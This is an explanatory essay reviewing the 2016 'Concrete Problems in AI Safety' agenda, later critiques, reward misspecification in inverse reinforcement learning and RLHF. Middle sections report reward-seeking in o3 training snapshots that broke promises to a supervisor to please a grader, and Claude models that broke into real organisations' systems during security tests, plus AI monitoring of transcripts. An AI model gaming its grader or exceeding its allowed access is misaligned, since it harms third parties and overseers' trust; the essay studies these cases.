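The two agendas still overlap a good deal. MIRI's list of eight topics includes limiting side effects and helping a human overseer judge a system's work, and Taylor and colleagues considered one of their problems technically the same as distributional shift. But they also asked how to build a system without the incentive to deceive its operators that the AI in Yudkowsky's fable has. The cleaning robot deceives people in a milder way, by hiding so that they can't point out new messes. MIRI's standard is the right one for a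 system that could cause a catastrophe, but it gave a researcher in 2016 fewer places to start. Taylor and colleagues said they spent less time on areas with existing research to build on.

### Could a new kind of AI make the work obsolete?

Even a very good solution could become irrelevant if people start building AI differently. Large cities in the 1890s had a serious problem with horse manure, and it would have made sense to look for better ways to remove it. Cars then ended that problem and brought new ones, such as exhaust fumes, that knowing about stables would not have prepared anyone for. Similarly, researchers who studied reward functions in 2016 were betting that future AI would still have something like them. The problem of distributional shift also assumes that a system learns first and is used afterwards, which would be a less suitable assumption if the system never stopped learning.

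In his 2022 series *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt in effect replied that well-chosen experiments carry over to future systems. One of his examples was adversarial inputs, which are images or other data altered slightly to fool a neural network. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as Steinhardt knew, they had affected every neural network since, despite large changes in how networks were trained. He also cited biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria and made discoveries that apply to humans.

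The reply is only partly convincing. The networks in his examples are all neural networks, so they show that findings can survive large changes within one approach, but not that they would survive its replacement. The biological example covers a wider range, but bacteria and humans share ancestors, as Steinhardt acknowledged. Nobody can settle the question in advance for every problem, but the spread of language models provided a test, because the 2016 paper has little about them and its running example is a robot.

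### Failures outside the machine

Raji and Dobbe (2024) raised a different objection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which they wrote as a workshop paper in 2020. They compared three of the five problems with real failures and found that the technical descriptions missed much of what had gone wrong.

In two fatal car crashes, safety mechanisms existed but people did not use them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators after the fact but rarely did, and American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have taken control but had come to rely too heavily on the car's Autopilot.

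Their example for scalable oversight was an IBM Watson system for advising on cancer treatment, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented the project from using patient records, so Watson based its advice on guidelines and journal articles. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted Watson enough to use it on real patients. The problem looks more like a lack of suitable data than evaluation that takes too much time or money, so the example only loosely fits the 2016 category.

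Raji and Dobbe also objected to the assumption that designers mean well. A company may know that its product harms other people and accept the harm, in which case calling it a "side effect" makes it sound accidental. Raji and Dobbe wanted the people harmed to have a say in what counts as safe.

They were right that the definition of an accident measures harm only against the designer's intentions. Amodei and colleagues said they were covering one class of problem and supported work on others, such as privacy and fairness, but that doesn't answer the criticism in the Uber case, which was an accident by any definition. The technical fault mattered too, though, because a car that had recognised the pedestrian would not have needed an attentive operator. Steinhardt's strategic assessment, which mentioned economists and policy experts, had left more room for non-technical concerns than the list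 that followed it.

### The revised agenda of 2021

Five years later, Steinhardt and Schulman helped to revise the list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021), a new roadmap written partly in response to the challenges that large models had introduced. It groups problems under robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering a system) and systemic safety (dealing with hazards in how people deploy the system). Distributional shift fits under robustness. Systemic safety had no counterpart among the five problems of 2016, and it brings back some of the breadth of Steinhardt's original list.

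The strategy for attracting researchers had not changed much. In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said he preferred to persuade people with interesting problems rather than philosophical arguments about alignment. He thought the field would not grow if it ignored near-term concerns.

### Reward hacking after language models

Reward hacking still occurs in language models, in a form that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" only partly anticipated. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve these models, with an automated "grader" scoring their answers. A model may learn to do the task, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly, and its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

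Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used training rather than stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt or might recognise a test.

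They applied this to snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. In a late snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 percentage points to 78. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so it apparently already behaved as if completion was rewarded.

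Across 14 coding tests, the researchers also planted beliefs about trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader over users and developers, while its choices that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate test, they compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version deliberately trained to cheat. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

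The o3 snapshots came from a run without safety training, so these rates don't describe the model that people used. The trend still counts against the three-way sorting of problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A reward-seeking model can emerge even if the grader rewards exactly the right behaviour throughout training, so the designer need not have written a wrong objective. More information about its situation might make the model behave worse, because it could detect when no grader was present. Steinhardt's 2015 argument that values are hard to learn from weak signals fits this problem better than any of the paper's five headings.

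### When the test was real

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret data. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic found the three cases among 141,006 test runs.

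Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers these and a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but Anthropic found no evidence that they tried to hide what they did. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

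The second fault is essentially the robot and the vase. The first is harder to classify. Amodei and colleagues worried that a system would fail to notice it was in a new environment, but these models had evidence that they were in one and explained it away. People had also told the models something false, and the misconfiguration is the sort of engineering error that Raji and Dobbe wanted safety researchers to take seriously.

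A false description can't be the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a similar test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). This rate isn't comparable with the tiny fraction in Anthropic's own review, which included runs where a model might merely have been able to reach the internet, and counted only break-ins. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally limit their use for hacking.

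The investigation was an exercise in scalable oversight. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had suggested in 2016 that one AI system could check another, but warned that the checker would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the system it was checking, whereas Anthropic used Claude to check Claude.

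## Why can a model that predicts people well still misread their values?

Training a model to predict people's actions corrects its mistakes about what they do, but not about why they do it. With enough data, a well-specified model will usually get the reasons right too, but a mis-specified model can stay wrong about them however good its predictions are. The 2017 posts are about this problem, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already discussed a version of it in its section on distributional shift.

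Amodei and colleagues considered a model trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and used on another, $p^*$. If only the distribution of inputs $x$ has changed, and the output still depends on them in the same way, engineers can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. This works badly when the settings have little in common, because a few examples then get enormous weights. If the model family is well-specified, the same parameters are best in both settings, but they noted that real models often fail this condition.

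They also considered partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and few or none about the rest. For example, suppose that

$$y = \langle w, x\rangle + v, \qquad E[v \mid x] = 0,$$

so that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise that averages zero whatever the inputs are. This is enough to find the weights $w$, and they remain the best ones for squared error even if the inputs change. Economists have many tools of this kind, though it was unclear whether these would work for tasks as complex as those of modern machine learning. Amodei and colleagues also suggested treating distributional shift as a counterfactual question, about what would have happened if the world had been different in a certain way. Steinhardt developed this idea in January 2017.

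### A line through a curve

Steinhardt illustrated the problem with a straight line fitted to part of a quadratic curve. The curve $y = x^2$ can serve as a numerical example. If the data cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, the best line is $y = x - 1/6$, which is never off by more than 1/6. If they cover the interval from 2 to 3, the best line is $y = 5x - 37/6$, which is just as accurate there. Someone who wants to know how steeply $y$ rises with $x$ would get 1 from the first dataset and 5 from the second, and a billion more points from the same interval would not change either answer. At $x = 3$, the line from the first interval predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9.

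What Steinhardt called mis-specification error occurs because the best-performing model is different in different situations. More data does not fix this error, though it does fix overfitting, in which a model is too complex for the amount of data and fits the noise.

The slope of the line has no true value, since the curve has no single slope. A person's preferences may have a true value, but a model may not find it. Steinhardt's example is a model that predicts which drinks people buy by estimating how much each person likes each drink. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data leave out the temperature. The model might credit another variable that correlates with warm weather, become less certain about what people like, or treat the drinks as closer in appeal than they are so that chance can explain the variation. It could still predict purchases well, even if the latent variable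 called "the utility function" doesn't accurately represent what people like.

Steinhardt proposed judging a model by whether it predicts well across many situations that could have occurred, including those that would follow from an intervention. The model would then have to get right any aspect of a person's preferences that would affect their actions in one of these situations. He admitted that it was less clear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes the situations that didn't happen. A commenter on his post couldn't see how counterfactuals get around mis-specification. That objection seems right if the proposal is a method, but the proposal is more useful as a test. No straight line passes the test on both intervals of the curve, so we should try another kind of model instead of looking for the right slope.

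### From actions to a reward function

Steinhardt and Evans applied this to inverse reinforcement learning. The program's assumptions about human behaviour enter the Bayesian formula for IRL through the factor $P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$, the chance that someone who wanted $R$ would take action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. A common choice for this factor is *Boltzmann rationality*,

$$P(a \mid s, R) \;\propto\; e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)},$$

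where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$, and $\beta$ controls how reliably they choose the best action. Such a person makes mistakes, but only random ones, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

This factor can be wrong about what the person did. If the program treats an impossible action as available to someone, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. In a video of two pilots, one might hit back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether this reveals anything about his values depends on mental processes that the video doesn't show.

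The program can also be wrong about what people know. If it assumes that someone knew a café had closed, it may infer that they went there because they wanted a walk. If it doesn't account for forgetting, it may infer that a person who keeps resetting a password enjoys doing so.

Long-term plans are difficult to infer partly because most data consist of brief records of many different people. If a politician's support rises by two points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% left. Even companies that follow the same people for years mostly see their online activity. A company might record a student reading course notes every night but not the exam or the internship that made the reading worthwhile.

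### Alice's deadline

In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the program has to infer $R$, the reward she gets from finishing. Finishing later reduces the reward very slightly, so a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two models. The "Optimal" model assumes that Alice is rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it wrongly assigns very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she finishes on day nine, its estimate of $R$ returns almost to where it began, because it can fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very noisy.

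The "Possibly Discounting" model also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. If effort feels half as bad to Alice when it comes tomorrow instead of today, she will prefer to start tomorrow, and she will have the same preference each day until no days are left. This model never assigns high probability to her not caring about the task.

The improvement depended on the researchers knowing which bias to include. The simulation therefore supports Evans's earlier work on adding psychological detail to IRL, but it doesn't show that a program could discover the bias itself.

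### Ninety-nine dull days

Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it makes two small errors about how the person pursues that goal, it scores only 98%, below the model that gets their values wrong.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose the "enjoys boring work" model gives boring work a 99% chance every day, so it gives what actually happens on day 100 only a 1% chance. The goal model is vaguer about details and gives each day's actual behaviour a 94% chance. The IRL formula multiplies the daily chances, so it favours the wrong model by a factor of about 1.8. It would favour the goal model only if that model's daily figure were at least about 94.6%.

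If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the winning model would wrongly predict that the person would ignore it and keep doing the boring work. Steinhardt's remedy of testing across counterfactual situations could in principle catch this mistake. Steinhardt and Evans also suggested paying special attention to predictions closely tied to the reward function, such as the one for day 100.

They considered the objection that real behaviour is richer than this. People who study for an exam do it differently from people who read for fun, so a model that has the goal right should also predict the details better. They replied that linguists describe sentences as trees, but the most successful language models at the time mostly treated text as a sequence of words, and models built around trees had done worse. The tree structure mattered only in unusual sentences, so getting it right barely improved a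 model's score.

Later evidence has weakened this reply. Neural language models trained only to predict text represent a good deal of grammatical structure, although nobody built syntax trees into them. With enough data and a flexible enough design, a model could improve its predictions by getting even rare sentences right. The same could happen with long-term goals, since the shortcut and the hundredth day will appear somewhere in a large enough record of human life. But a model can learn the right theory this way only if that theory sometimes predicts different behaviour from the wrong one. Researchers can also check a model's grammar against linguists' syntax trees, but they have no similar collection of people's true values.

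### Does Bob value smoking?

Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. He might be in denial about the health effects, or believe that he would start again whatever happened. Steinhardt and Evans thought that an AI assistant should not encourage his habit, for example by offering him cigarettes at random moments, because he may not value smoking. But the theory that he values it accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of counterfactual situations. They concluded that the remedy from the previous post fails here, because standard IRL would not find Bob's true values even with unlimited data from random counterfactual scenarios.

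The example assumes without proof that Bob doesn't value smoking. Even if he does, the argument holds as long as two people could smoke in all the same situations when only one of them would be glad to be rid of the habit. Anyone who insists that these two must have the same values has to claim that addiction never makes people act against what they want, and few smokers would accept that.

A better response is that the two would differ in some situation, such as after a month of careful thought, or when a researcher asks them how they feel. Steinhardt and Evans were open to this, and discussed the view that people's choices come closer to their true values when they spend more time and effort choosing, so that predicting choices "under reflection" might be enough. I think this partly rescues the counterfactual remedy, but someone still has to decide that Bob's thoughts after a month of reflection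 count for more than his next thousand cigarettes, and they can't settle that by looking at his behaviour.

### Would a more capable learner get it right?

A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that a capable AI would treat learning human values as a research project, considering other kinds of model and switching to whichever worked best, rather than keep fitting straight lines to an obvious parabola.

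"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) argues that a learner's model can be mis-specified even if the family of models includes every possible computer program. A finite amount of data can only identify programs up to a certain length, and the program that describes reality may be longer. This is correct, but it isn't very worrying by itself, since a shorter program might be close enough.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave a stronger answer by assuming that the learner already predicts perfectly. They described a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns $R$ into behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. Even a learner that knows $\pi$ exactly can't rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn each one into the same behaviour.

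Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that some of the simplest ones are absurd. The sensible explanation of Alice's behaviour is that she wants to finish her paper but tends to procrastinate. Absurd explanations are that she wants nothing and merely behaves as she does, that she is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she is doing at each moment, or that she wants the reverse and is perfectly bad at getting it. Each of these takes little more to describe than her behaviour does. Flipping the signs of both the reward function and the planner in the sensible explanation gives another explanation that is about as simple as the original.

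The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. They conjectured that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and supported this by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational. The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the task was hopeless. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Programmers could try to supply some of these assumptions. Language models may have picked up many of them from human writing, which often explains why people do things they regret. That would make a capable learner much better at guessing what Bob wants, but only because its training data included other people's judgements about cases like his.

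### How wrong can the human model be?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) identified these errors for the usual models, assuming unlimited data. If a program assumes people are perfectly rational, any error in that assumption can lead it to infer the wrong values. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it still correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving when its value of $\beta$ is wrong. If it only needs to identify the best way of behaving, it is enough that people choose the best action more often than any other and occasionally try everything else.

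Alice doesn't meet even this condition, because on most days her most likely choice is the wrong one. None of the usual models is robust to a mistake about how actions affect the world or about the discount rate $\gamma$, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

The discount rate matters because of an ambiguity that behaviour can't resolve. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and add

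$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a long sequence of moves, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting point, so they don't affect what anyone does. But if the program uses $\gamma_1$ and the person's real rate is $\gamma_2$, an extra $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$ remains at each step. With rates of 0.99 and 0.98, that is only a hundredth of $\Phi$. Nothing limits the size of $\Phi$, though, so the remainder can outweigh everything the person really cares about.

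Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct conclusions, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of behaving identically. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be about 0.5 or more. They found the same for errors about how the world works, and a similar problem when the observed behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts.

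These are worst cases. A program biased toward small or simple reward functions would rarely select one with an enormous $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate noted that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the true one is still among them. They left open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, the kind needed to model Alice.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They also constructed cases in which a tiny bias in behaviour leads to a huge error in the inferred reward, but the bias had to affect exactly the actions in the dataset. They proved that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the error in the human model. Roughly, the condition means that raising the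 reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward in simple grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including in tests with human players.

Skalse and Abate objected that the condition is opaque and that two reward functions can have similar parameters but recommend opposite behaviour. A limitation that matters more for the 2017 posts is that the bound of Hong and colleagues depends on how well the human model would predict people *if it were given their true reward function*. Researchers normally see only how well it predicts with the reward function it has inferred. If Bob doesn't value smoking, a rational model with his true values would wrongly predict that he takes the treatment. Because this error is large, the bound allows a large mistake in the inferred values, even though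 the same model with the wrong values predicts his behaviour very well.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers now train language models largely without classical IRL, but they make a similar inference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. It usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry* assumption, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Under this assumption, people choose the higher-reward answer more often when the difference in reward is larger.

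Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that a Bradley–Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally important.

Xing (2026) showed in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that the assumption can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three answers, B the next and C the worst, but people find some differences easier to notice than others. About 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet if each pair is equally common, the fitted model ranks B above A, because B's wide margin over C raises its score. Collecting more votes would only make the wrong ranking more certain, as with the line and the curve.

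Xing checked whether real votes have this kind of inconsistency by analysing 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in the results did not fit any single set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce on average. The effect is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. It might also come from pooling different people and questions, so it is only indirect evidence that limited attention causes the inconsistency.

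More votes of the same kind can't distinguish a small difference from one that is hard to see, but other measurements, such as response time, might. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, Xing found that a single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference. Response time gave more, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Companies that collect human feedback could also record response times, although there may be more reasons for a slow choice between essays than between bars.
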